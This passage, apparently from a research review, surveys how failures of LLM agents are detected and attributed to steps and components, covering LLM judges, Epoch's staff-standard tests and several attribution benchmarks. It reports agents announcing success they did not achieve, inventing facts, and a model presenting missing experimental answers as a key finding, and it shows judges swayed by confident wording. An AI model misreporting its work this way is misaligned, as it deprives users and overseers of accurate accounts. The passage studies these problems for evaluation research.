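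The surrounding code also has silent failures. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested three widely used agent frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. Even an error message from these frameworks is ambiguous, because a framework bug and a caller's mistake can raise the same kind of exception. The tool reads the frameworks' type rules and documentation, generates valid but extreme inputs, and checks the results against the intended behaviour. It found 40 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed 30 and fixed 26.

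A mock can't show what the real model will do. The test of the flight agent would pass even if the real model asked for fares to Dallas or never called the fare tool.

### When people hold the standard

Users are often the first people to judge an agent's results, after its release. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) describes how users of Claude Research, Anthropic's system for answering open-ended questions, reported that it was missing information that was easy to find. The developers then knew that the system had failed, but until they added tracing, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the search queries, the choice of sources or a faulty tool. Users can report such an omission only if they know the information exists, and users of a research agent often don't know that.

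Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, judged AI models by the standard it applies to its own staff. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the rubric they would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's items on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or sent back work of that quality from a person.

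In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The write-up presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. An outcome check for a completed report would not catch this error, and a reader who saw only the conclusion might well believe it. Catching it required someone who knew how to set up such an experiment.

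Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model can evidently do well on benchmarks and still produce work that Epoch's staff wouldn't accept.

These results are evidence against the strict claim that missing specifications make errors undetectable. Nobody had written a complete specification of a good Epoch chart, but when Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered one despite having many examples of the house style, the staff still recognized that it was bad. Under the first premise, judging an output requires a standard, and here people supplied it from experience, with a rubric to help them apply it. However, this method requires skilled people to review every output, which is practical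 for 11 tasks but not for a customer-service agent that handles thousands of requests a day.

### How well do LLM judges spot false success?

An LLM judge is fast and cheap enough to read far more runs than people can. Its verdicts are more authoritative when it can apply a written rule, such as a company's refund policy.

Advani tested five judges, each with five prompts, on 295 of the tau2-bench runs, split about equally among false successes, true successes and failures the agent had admitted. One prompt presented the whole run and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The others removed the closing message, added a checklist of five criteria, removed everything the agent had written, or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn. In another test, three of the judges also received the benchmark's full specification of the task, which the agents had never seen.

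Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge would get 1. No combination passed 0.65:

| Judge | Whole run | Best of the five prompts | With the full specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
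| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.573 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.528 |

The judges seem to have taken confident language as evidence of success. They rated runs that ended with an assertion as more complete than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest when Advani removed the closing message.

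A missing specification can't explain the last column. In tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database, so the specification and the recorded tool calls should be enough to tell whether it completed the task. Advani concludes that the judges had this information and failed to use it.

Advani also reports a best AUROC of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld. Unlike the tau2-bench figures, this number doesn't show how well the judges told failure from success, because the AppWorld sample contained no successful runs. It measures whether judges gave false successes higher suspicion scores than admitted failures. A perfect judge would be equally sure that both had failed, and would score 0.5.

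Advani got better results with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in runs whose outcome was already known. Classifiers of this kind reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen, well above the judge's 0.64. The paper also compares how many false successes each method finds when it may flag a tenth of runs for human review. One classifier finds 72% and the best judge finds 13%, but AUROC is the fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are. The precision figures beside the two percentages imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could find only about 22% of the false successes.

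The classifier is also subject to the oracle problem, because it learned from runs labelled by the benchmark's outcome checks. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell below 0.70. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simple version back to about 0.8, but labelling those examples requires a standard. Half of the runs the classifier flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms.

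All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced them, so a judge built today could score higher than 0.65. Newer models can still misread a failed run, as GPT-6 Astra did when it mistook missing answers in its own experiment for a finding. That single example doesn't show how reliably such models would judge other agents.

Judges may also do better if they can gather evidence beyond a fixed transcript. The judge in *LogicHunter* looks up documentation, reads the source code and runs small tests before it decides whether odd behaviour is a bug. Long and colleagues found that 91% of the bugs it reported were real, compared with 29% for the best judge that couldn't gather evidence. This figure doesn't measure how many bugs the judge missed, and it may not carry over to agents whose tasks nobody has written down, because framework code has documentation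 to consult. For a customer-service agent, the equivalent would be a judge that queries the refund database before it gives a verdict.

### What developers test in practice

Hasan and colleagues examined the unit tests, which each check one small part of a program, in 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, which mostly behave the same way every time. The part where a model plans the agent's actions received less than 5% of the effort, and prompts appeared in around 1% of tests.

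Developers mostly adapted familiar testing methods to cope with varying output. For example, they might check that a reply contained a required item instead of comparing it word for word with an expected answer, or check that bad input produced an error. Methods designed for the randomness of language models, such as those in the DeepEval library, appeared in about 1% of tests.

This pattern fits the argument about specifications, since developers mostly tested the parts whose correct behaviour they could state without first having to decide what it should be. Another possible explanation is that tests that call a real model take time and money. The study also covered only unit tests in public code, so it would not have counted a company that evaluates its agent's decisions in a separate system or has staff read transcripts. Still, the shortage of prompt tests leaves developers exposed to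 silent model updates like the one in the smart-home example.

*Tangent*, another 2026 study of open-source agent projects, by Huo and colleagues, found that only about 7–8% of tests dealt with requirements such as security, speed or recovery from faults, and most of those concerned security. Developers also had no accepted measure of when they had tested enough. For ordinary code, they can count the lines or branches that tests run, but these counts don't record an agent's choice of tools, which can also cause a failure. Developers instead relied on their own judgement, for example by sampling traces or setting an acceptable failure rate.

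Research has a similar imbalance. Ge and colleagues sorted 355 papers on building agents by stage of development. Testing accounted for the largest share of the contributions, and the smallest share went to requirements, the stage at which developers establish what an agent is supposed to do.

Many developers read traces in commercial and open-source tools that display each message and tool call. Huo and colleagues observe that these tools are usually separate from the test suite, and that developers rarely turn their manual checks into automatic tests. A developer who spots an invented refund in a trace may fix that case without adding a test that would catch the next one.

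## How accurately can the responsible component and step be found?

Failure attribution is the search for the component and step responsible for a failed run. Researchers usually test it by giving a language model the run's trace and comparing its answer with one that experts agreed on. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step. If a web-browsing agent acts at steps 4, 9 and 15 and the fault is at step 9, a model that answers "step 15" has identified the right agent but the wrong step. A developer who knows only the agent knows whose prompt to read, but may still have to check dozens of steps to find the fault.

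### Which step counts as responsible

Most of this research uses a counterfactual definition from Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it in symbols. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ̃ᵢ be the run that would have followed if the agent acting at step *i* had acted correctly. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction turns failure into success:

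*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(τ̃ᵢ) = 0 }

In the chat task from the first section, the agent renamed its account, but it might still have saved the run by searching the staff directory during one of the early waiting turns. Under the definition, the renaming is the responsible step because it came first.

Applying the definition requires knowing what the correct action at step *i* would have been. With the $640 plane ticket, either component could have added the taxes, and the fare finder acted first. It would be responsible if its contract required it to include taxes, but it made no error if the contract specifies base fares. Choosing the earliest step helps when there are several errors, but it doesn't establish which steps were errors, and experts sometimes disagree about that.

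### First results on Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on tasks that need several steps of searching and reasoning. CaptainAgent, which automatically assembles a team of agents for each task, produced 126 of the runs, and these average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Some of those runs have as many as 130 steps.

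The benchmark's creators tried three ways of showing a trace to a model:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers responsible.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the trace contains the fault, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

Binary search needs only five decisions for a 32-step trace, but one wrong decision leads to the wrong step. If the model picks the correct half 80% of the time, it gets all five right with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It also has to choose a half before it has identified the fault. In the step-by-step method, a single false alarm stops the search before the model has read how the run ended.

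None of the three methods worked well with the models of the time. Liao and colleagues compared them without giving them the correct answer to the task. Step accuracy was 5–7% on long traces and 16–18% on short ones, compared with 4.2% and 19.1% for random choice, so all three did slightly worse than chance on short traces. All-at-once was much better at naming the agent, with 48% accuracy on long traces and 60% on short ones, compared with 12% and 29% for chance.

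### Following an error through the trace

After a fault, many later steps look wrong because they rely on its output. EMFA, the method that Liao and colleagues propose, tries to separate the original error from these consequences in five stages:

1. It derives a success specification from the user's request alone, such as the kind of answer expected and any required source, format or date. It then finds the late step where the run visibly falls short.
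2. It divides the trace into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It works backwards from the visible failure to collect the steps that fed into it. It then goes forwards through them and marks where an error appears, spreads, changes or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat an attempt without making progress.
4. It picks up to two suspects from the spreading errors and up to two from the loops.
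5. For each suspect, it asks the model whether a minimal correction at that step would have prevented the failure. It makes this judgement without re-running the agent.

With GPT-4o, EMFA reached a step accuracy of 32.8% on long traces and 50.0% on short ones. Accuracy fell to 19.0% and 29.4% when the model picked suspects directly instead of tracing the error, with the final check still in place. Removing the search for loops mattered mostly on short traces, where it lowered accuracy to 33.3%. Three newer open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o inside EMFA, perhaps because EMFA's prompts suit GPT-4o.

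The success specification covers only the task as a whole, so EMFA also relies on general rules about responsibility to choose between candidates, such as rules on whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. These rules substitute for the contracts that the systems lack. A general rule may be wrong for a particular system, and some of EMFA's gain may come from rules that match how people labelled Who&When.

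A user's complaint can supply part of the missing standard. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, start from messages in which a user points out a mistake, work out what the user expected instead, and trace the problem back from there. A model then judges hypothetical repairs. On traces from a telecommunications agent, some with several root causes, recall rose by 32.5% relative to the strongest competing method. A combined score that also penalises false alarms rose by only 9.6%. When a trace contains no complaint, SIRCA writes a substitute from what is known about the failure. It reports relative gains in accuracy of 36.6% on Who&When's short traces and 13.5% on the long ones. (A rise from 30% to 41% would be a relative gain of about 37%.)

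### What stronger models changed

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) gave Who&When traces to much newer models with a direct prompt in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table compares the best of them with the results from Liao and colleagues, which are in the first three rows.

| Method | Short traces: agent | Short traces: step | Long traces: agent | Long traces: step |
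|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, all-at-once | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o with EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The last three rows seem to cover only about half of the benchmark. Their percentages fit samples of 63 short and 28 long traces, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on long traces is a single run. On long traces, the large models had step accuracies of 25–39%, compared with at most 11% for the small open models, so it is hard to see why Zheng and colleagues call the large models' lead modest.

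Better models therefore roughly tripled step accuracy on short traces, and raised it by more on long ones, without any added specification. At least part of the early difficulty was that the models weren't capable enough. Even at the best scores, the step is misidentified in about half of the short cases and three-fifths of the long ones. Filtering out unlikely steps before a model chooses has produced similar results. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy for agents and 50.0% for steps.

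Models may also fail to use information already present in their internal activations. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of seven small models. For Qwen 7B on short traces, the probe found 47.6% of the responsible steps, while the best prompt found 14.3%. If the model holds that information but doesn't report it, the cause isn't a missing specification. But the probe was trained on labelled failures, which the prompted model was not given, and some of its lead could come from patterns in the labels. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 37.5% of the faults in 126 Who&When runs with a program that only compares the words and word fragments in each step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested raw activations and found that they separate responsible steps from the rest only weakly.

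### What inputs, configuration and the right answer add

Who&When's traces record what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If an agent doesn't use a date, the trace doesn't show whether it ignored the date or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When's runs.

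Their own benchmark, TraceElephant (April 2026), also records the inputs. It contains 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single software-repair agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as components. The failures arose naturally, and three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled them. The responsible step is the earliest one at which failure became inevitable, taking each component's role into account. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later should have caught it, the verifier is responsible. This assumes the verifier had a duty to check, the kind of duty a contract would state.

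Chen and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o for the attribution. The best method that only read the traces let GPT-4o work as an agent, which could skim all the outputs, open the full input of any step and then submit an answer. They measured how it performed when they hid parts of the record:

| Information available | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or design | 57% | 23% |
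| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The hidden configuration and design include the agents' prompts, their tools, the design documentation and the code. These are the closest thing most such systems have to a statement of what each component should do. Without them, agent accuracy fell by nine points and step accuracy by seven.

For that table, GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the task. Chen and colleagues repeated the attribution without it, which tests directly how much a standard for the final result helps someone looking for the fault:

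| Method | Agent accuracy with / without the answer | Step accuracy with / without the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.2% / 58.0% | 28.1% / 22.7% |
| Step-by-step | 60.9% / 54.0% | 16.7% / 12.5% |
| Binary search | 38.9% / 37.4% | 12.9% / 9.1% |
| GPT-4o as an agent | 65.9% / 59.1% | 30.3% / 26.1% |

Having the correct answer helped every method, but not by much. For GPT-4o as an agent, the results for the three systems work out to 67 of 220 steps correctly identified with the answer and 57 without it, so it got 153 wrong even with the answer. A variant that also re-ran the suspect steps scored 33.3% with the answer and 27.6% without it.

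A correct final answer doesn't specify how each intermediate step should have gone. Suppose the right answer to a question is 17 and the agent replies 14. If 14 first appears at step 12, when the agent misreads a table, someone who knows the right answer can find the fault almost immediately. But if the planner chose the wrong website at step 2, knowing that the answer is 17 doesn't reveal which website it should have chosen. The results for Magentic-One fit this explanation. Step accuracy was 52% for faults late in the run, 19% for those in the middle and 8% for early ones, which often involve planning.

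For SWE-Agent, the "answer" was the test results, which were even less informative because every run in the benchmark had failed. Having them helped each method find the correct step in only one to three more of the 44 runs.

A small gain here is consistent with the argument about specifications, because its first premise requires a standard for each component as well as one for the whole task. It also fits that hiding the configuration and design lowered step accuracy more than withholding the answer did. This comparison is only suggestive, because those documents describe how the system works as well as what each part should do. GPT-4o didn't receive a full set of contracts in the study, so the experiment didn't measure how much they would have added. A newer model might also benefit more from the answer, or need it less because it could solve the task itself.

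### Errors that researchers plant

Labelling natural failures takes a lot of expert time, so many researchers create failures by planting errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) exactly replays the beginnings of successful runs and then injects errors, producing 12,326 failed runs whose responsible step is known in advance. The word-based program by Duan and colleagues found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text runs, but in 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural failures when it was trained and tested on those.

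Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that planted errors often leave clues to their location. In two of the benchmark's systems, a classifier that read the reasoning at each step in isolation picked the faulty step in 95–100% of runs. It had no access to the task or the other steps, so it couldn't have detected a contradiction with them. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error.

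A similar split appears in AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A word-based classifier located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. All of the coding failures were planted, so the kind of task may explain part of the gap. These results are also a reason for some caution about models trained on planted errors, such as the one in *AgenTracer* (2026), although that model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When.

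Natural faults aren't always harder to find than planted ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of faults in data pipelines, GPT-5's first guess at the root cause was right in 70% of attempts on real incidents and 43% of attempts on planted ones. Almost all the real incidents were silent logic errors, but there were only ten of them.

### Are broken tools easier to locate than bad decisions?

Engineers can define a working tool more easily than a sensible plan. A working tool returns the requested data without an error and within a reasonable time. If missing standards make faults hard to find, operational faults like a broken tool should be easier to find. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues planted such faults to build AgentChaosBench, released in August 2026.

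One study ran five applications, including a database assistant and a book writer, and injected ten types of fault into tools, model inputs, messages between agents, and guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests). The runs produced 250 faulty traces and 25 normal ones. Five models then read a condensed version of each trace and had to identify the type of fault and the component affected.

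Overall, the models did badly. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right component first in 31% of cases and the right type of fault in 24.8%, where guessing would give about 9%. It got both right in 22%. The 31% isn't directly comparable with the 66% for agents in TraceElephant, because the systems and models differ and the candidates here include tools as well as agents. But it gives no reason to think that operational faults, as a group, are easy to locate.

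The average hides large differences in how often DeepSeek-v4-pro included the right type of fault among its top three guesses:

| Fault | Evidence in the trace | Recognised, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | Error status | 24 |
| Message between agents times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Tool is slow | Delay of about 15 seconds | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 10 |
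| Message between agents is slow | Delay, often masked by other work | 7 |
| Tool returns corrupted output | Output differs from a normal run | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Unexpected tool and data | 3 |
| Tool call repeats | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Guardrail lets a request through | A "pass" verdict | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | Unusually large output | 0 |

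The two types that the model nearly always recognised come with an error message, so the trace already shows that something went wrong. A reader has to know the intended recipient to spot a misdirected task, and the correct data to spot a corrupted output. This pattern supports the first premise. The repeated calls fit that premise less well, because the model missed nearly all of them even though the condensed trace listed how many times each call occurred. It may have classified them as ordinary retries, which these applications also make.

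*VERSE* (2026) reports a similar spread in accuracy for finding the exact step. A model named the right step in only 36.9% of 1,354 traces, each with one planted fault, but in 95.6% of those where the fault was a corrupted tool argument.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a normal run of the same task for comparison. Such a run offers more guidance than a final answer because it shows one way each step can go. For Qwen3-14B, it raised recognition of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. A reader can detect both faults by comparing size or duration with the normal run. But recognition of corrupted outputs fell by 5–15 points across the models tested, perhaps because a plausible wrong output doesn't differ from a right one in any consistent way.

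Recognition of bypassed guardrails didn't improve either. Zhang and colleagues explain that the request was harmless, so the guardrail had passed it in the normal run too. But elsewhere they define this fault as letting through a request that the policy forbids. If the request was harmless, the guardrail gave the same verdict in both runs, so comparing them can't reveal the fault. If the request was forbidden, a model could recognise the bypass only by knowing the policy.

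## Does every failure have one faulty step?

Every accuracy figure for failure attribution measures how often a model's answer matches a label that names one step, so the figures mean little unless the labels are sound. Jin and colleagues use the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, which they call "unique by definition". There can't be more than one such step, but there may be none. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day, using a price tool that always leaves out taxes. Correcting only the day would still leave the ticket over the user's budget, and correcting only the price would still leave it on the wrong day. Neither correction alone saves the run, so there may be no step that fits the definition.

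Even in a run with a simpler history, researchers can name different steps as the faulty one, depending on how they define a faulty step and what they think each component had to do.

### An invented fact and a verifier that misses it

Suppose a user asks a team of agents what year a museum opened. The correct answer is 1913, and the run goes like this:

1. A planner asks a researcher to find the year.
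2. The researcher finds no page that gives it and reports "1931".
3. A writer puts 1931 into a draft answer.
4. A verifier approves the draft without looking anything up.
5. The planner sends the answer to the user.

Step 2 is the responsible step under Who&When's definition, because it is the earliest mistake and a correct year there would have made the run succeed.

*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the "first unrecoverable failure" instead. Annotators read each trace twice. They first mark every failure, including those the agent later recovers from, and then choose the earliest failure in the causal chain that the agent never recovers from. In the museum run, they would mark steps 2 and 4 and choose step 2, because nobody corrected the year.

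This rule picks a different step from Who&When's when an agent recovers from an early mistake. In one Who&When trace, the orchestrator recovered from the failure labeled in the benchmark when it switched from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file or path, and Barke and colleagues label that step.

Chen and colleagues would blame step 4, because their benchmark, TraceElephant, holds a verifier responsible for an error it had a duty to catch.

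But the verifier may not have had that duty. Its instructions might have required it to check only that the answer was a four-digit year. The researcher's instructions might have allowed guesses, on the assumption that someone would check them later. The table shows who is responsible under each set of duties.

| Duties | Earliest correctable mistake | Earliest failure never recovered from | Missed duty to check |
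|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher reports only sourced facts; verifier checks facts | Researcher | Researcher | Verifier |
| Researcher reports only sourced facts; verifier checks only the format | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher |
| Researcher may guess; verifier checks facts | Verifier | Verifier | Verifier |

The trace is the same in every row. An investigator with a specification would know which row applies, and in two of the three rows all the definitions would then agree.

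In the top row, the contracts don't identify a single faulty step. The researcher and the verifier both broke their contracts, while the writer was entitled to assume that the year had a source. A developer with those contracts would know to repair both components, but a benchmark that requires a single faulty step needs an additional convention for choosing between them.

TraceElephant's formal definition depends more on what each component is responsible for than its notation suggests. Under this definition, the faulty step is the earliest one at which failure is inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation from there fails. Taken literally, failure would rarely be inevitable before the end of a run. Even after the verifier's approval, the planner could have looked up the museum before it replied, and a language model might do so on some attempts. Chen and colleagues avoid this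 result by assuming a recovery only when some component is responsible for making it.

One solution is to record more than one point in each failed run. *Failure as a Process*, a study of coding agents, records three: the decisive error, the moment it becomes irreversible and the first observable sign of failure. The study covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In the museum run, the decisive error would be step 2, and it might become irreversible at step 5, when the answer is sent. The first sign would come when somebody noticed that the year was wrong. Recording all three points shows how long the team had to fix the error, which a single label does not show.

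### Runs with several errors, or none by the agent

Long runs often contain many errors. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, nearly seven per run on average, and about two-thirds of the runs had at least two. The shorter, more structured runs they studied came closer to having a single fault each. In 39 failed runs on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, they marked only 52 failures.

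Some failures aren't caused by the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. It labelled the steps that contributed to the failure in each of the other 88.

Missing information also makes it hard to choose a faulty step. In a third of the tau-bench failures, Barke and colleagues gave "under-specified user intent" as the root cause, meaning that the agent lacked information it needed to finish. Each of these runs still has a critical step marked in the benchmark. Before blaming the agent for that step, someone has to decide whether it should have asked the user for more information.

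### Three experts without a shared rule

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how far experts disagree when nobody tells them what a correct run looks like. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, was released in March. After interviews and trial annotations, the team hired three AI engineers with between five and more than ten years of experience. Each engineer read the same 289 failed runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, marked every step that seemed to have caused the failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours.

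All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them had marked. Another 27.8% were marked by two experts, and the remaining 56.1% by just one.

According to In and colleagues, the experts disagreed because they had different correct runs in mind. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts their starting with code, so the two blame different steps. This fits the argument about specifications, because the system could have done either and nobody had written down which it should do.

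The percentages probably exaggerate the disagreement about causes, though. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked. Suppose all three agree that step 2 ruined a run, and one of them also marks steps 3, 4 and 5 for repeating the mistake. Three of the four marked steps then each have only one vote, even though the experts agree about the origin. Some single votes may also be mistakes by the expert who marked the step, or oversights by the two who didn't.

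MP-Bench keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by votes. To test a model, the team asked it about each run three times and ranked the steps by how many of its answers included them. They then compared the two rankings using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that gives the most credit for putting the steps with the most votes at the top. Suppose three steps received three, two and one votes. A model that lists the two-vote step first and the three-vote step second, and omits the one-vote step, scores 0.82 on the simplest version of nDCG. A benchmark that accepted only the three-vote step would give the model's first choice no credit.

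On a version that gives extra weight to unanimous steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that the models were capable enough at attribution but looked bad at it because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

That conclusion is too strong. Ranking scores and exact-match accuracy aren't on the same scale, and extra wrong steps at the end of a list don't lower nDCG. Newer models have also done far better than GPT-4o on Who&When, whose single labels haven't changed, so model ability did matter. But GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 on MP-Bench's long runs, almost as high as the newer Claude model. The scoring rule and weaker models probably each explain part of the earlier results.

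Scoring that allows several answers can also make a bad method look good. Xu and Gao checked Aegis, a benchmark in which a method must name all the agents at fault in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2%, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Agreement under shared rules

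Annotators agree much more when they follow the same guidelines. Barke and colleagues had three annotators independently label 30 runs using one set of definitions. Agreement between each pair, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, before they discussed the uncertain cases. *CatchBench* (2026) reports 89.1% agreement for another benchmark, AgentProcessBench, whose annotators judged whether each of 8,509 steps was correct.

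These results count against the idea that attribution is a matter of taste, but the highest figures may not apply to the hardest question, which is identifying the exact step. Barke and colleagues take their kappa as a sign that their failure categories are well defined, so it may reflect agreement on the type of failure more than on its location. A third of their source systems for this check also produced very short runs, with a median of three steps, which left annotators little room to disagree about which step was faulty.

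The 89.1% measures agreement on whether each step was correct, and two people can agree that steps 2 and 4 were both wrong but disagree about which one caused the failure. It is also a raw percentage, uncorrected for chance agreement. If two annotators each marked 80% of steps correct, they would agree on 68% of steps by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). An agreement of 89.1% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.66, close to Chen and colleagues' figure for steps.

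High agreement also doesn't show that a definition picks out the real cause. One group of annotators could follow Barke and colleagues' rule and unanimously choose the museum researcher, while another followed Chen and colleagues' rule and unanimously chose the verifier. Both groups would be reliable, but a model that matched one perfectly would score zero against the other. The guidelines help because they specify the labelling task, which lets us tell when an annotator has mislabelled a run, but they don't specify what the agents in the run should have done.

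### When an agent simply stops

A computer can test some labels without annotators. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did this with SILENT-Bench, which they built on tau-bench. Each tau-bench task comes with a list of database changes that produce the right final state. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked at each point whether those changes could still produce the right state. If an agent's action made the right state unreachable, as canceling a booking that nobody can restore would, that action was the decisive step.

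Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent gave up while success was still possible. In one omission by a larger Llama model, the agent looked up an airline customer's details and then, without raising an error, politely transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

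None of that agent's steps made failure inevitable. Looking for the earliest correctable mistake doesn't help much either, because the agent could have started on the right course at almost any point. SILENT-Bench labels the point where the agent gave up, which is the transfer or, if there was none, the last tool call. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that this is a convention.

The convention puts most labels at the end of the run, so a rule can find them without using the run's content. The next table compares one such rule, always naming the last step, with methods that used the content, either by asking a language model or by looking for unusual internal activations. The failed runs come from several agents, all working on tau-bench tasks.

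| Agent and task | Failed runs | Always naming the last step | Method using the run's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | 15% | 32% |

Some runs had only one action, including 14 of the 34 airline failures by Llama 8B, so the last step was the only possible answer. The rule of naming the last step did worst on the Qwen runs, where about a third of the failures came from harmful changes to the database. When Naagarajan and Streif scored only failures with a confirmed decisive step, its advantage almost disappeared.

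Naagarajan and Streif also tried telling a model what the labels meant. Without that explanation, a Mistral model found the labelled step in 41% of Llama 8B's airline failures and 5% of Llama 70B's. When its instructions added that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, it found 85% and 31%. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that most of its errors came from applying a different definition of "decisive", not from an inability to read the run. The added sentence nearly gives away where the answer is, but the result still shows how much a low score can depend on an unstated definition.

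This evidence partly supports and partly weakens the argument about specifications. The benchmark specifies the correct final result precisely, yet about nine in ten of these failures still have no decisive step. A rule about the agent's conduct could supply one. If the airline's policy allowed a transfer only when the agent had no tool for the request, the needless transfer would break the policy at a definite step. The label would then mark a violation of the policy instead of depending on a convention.

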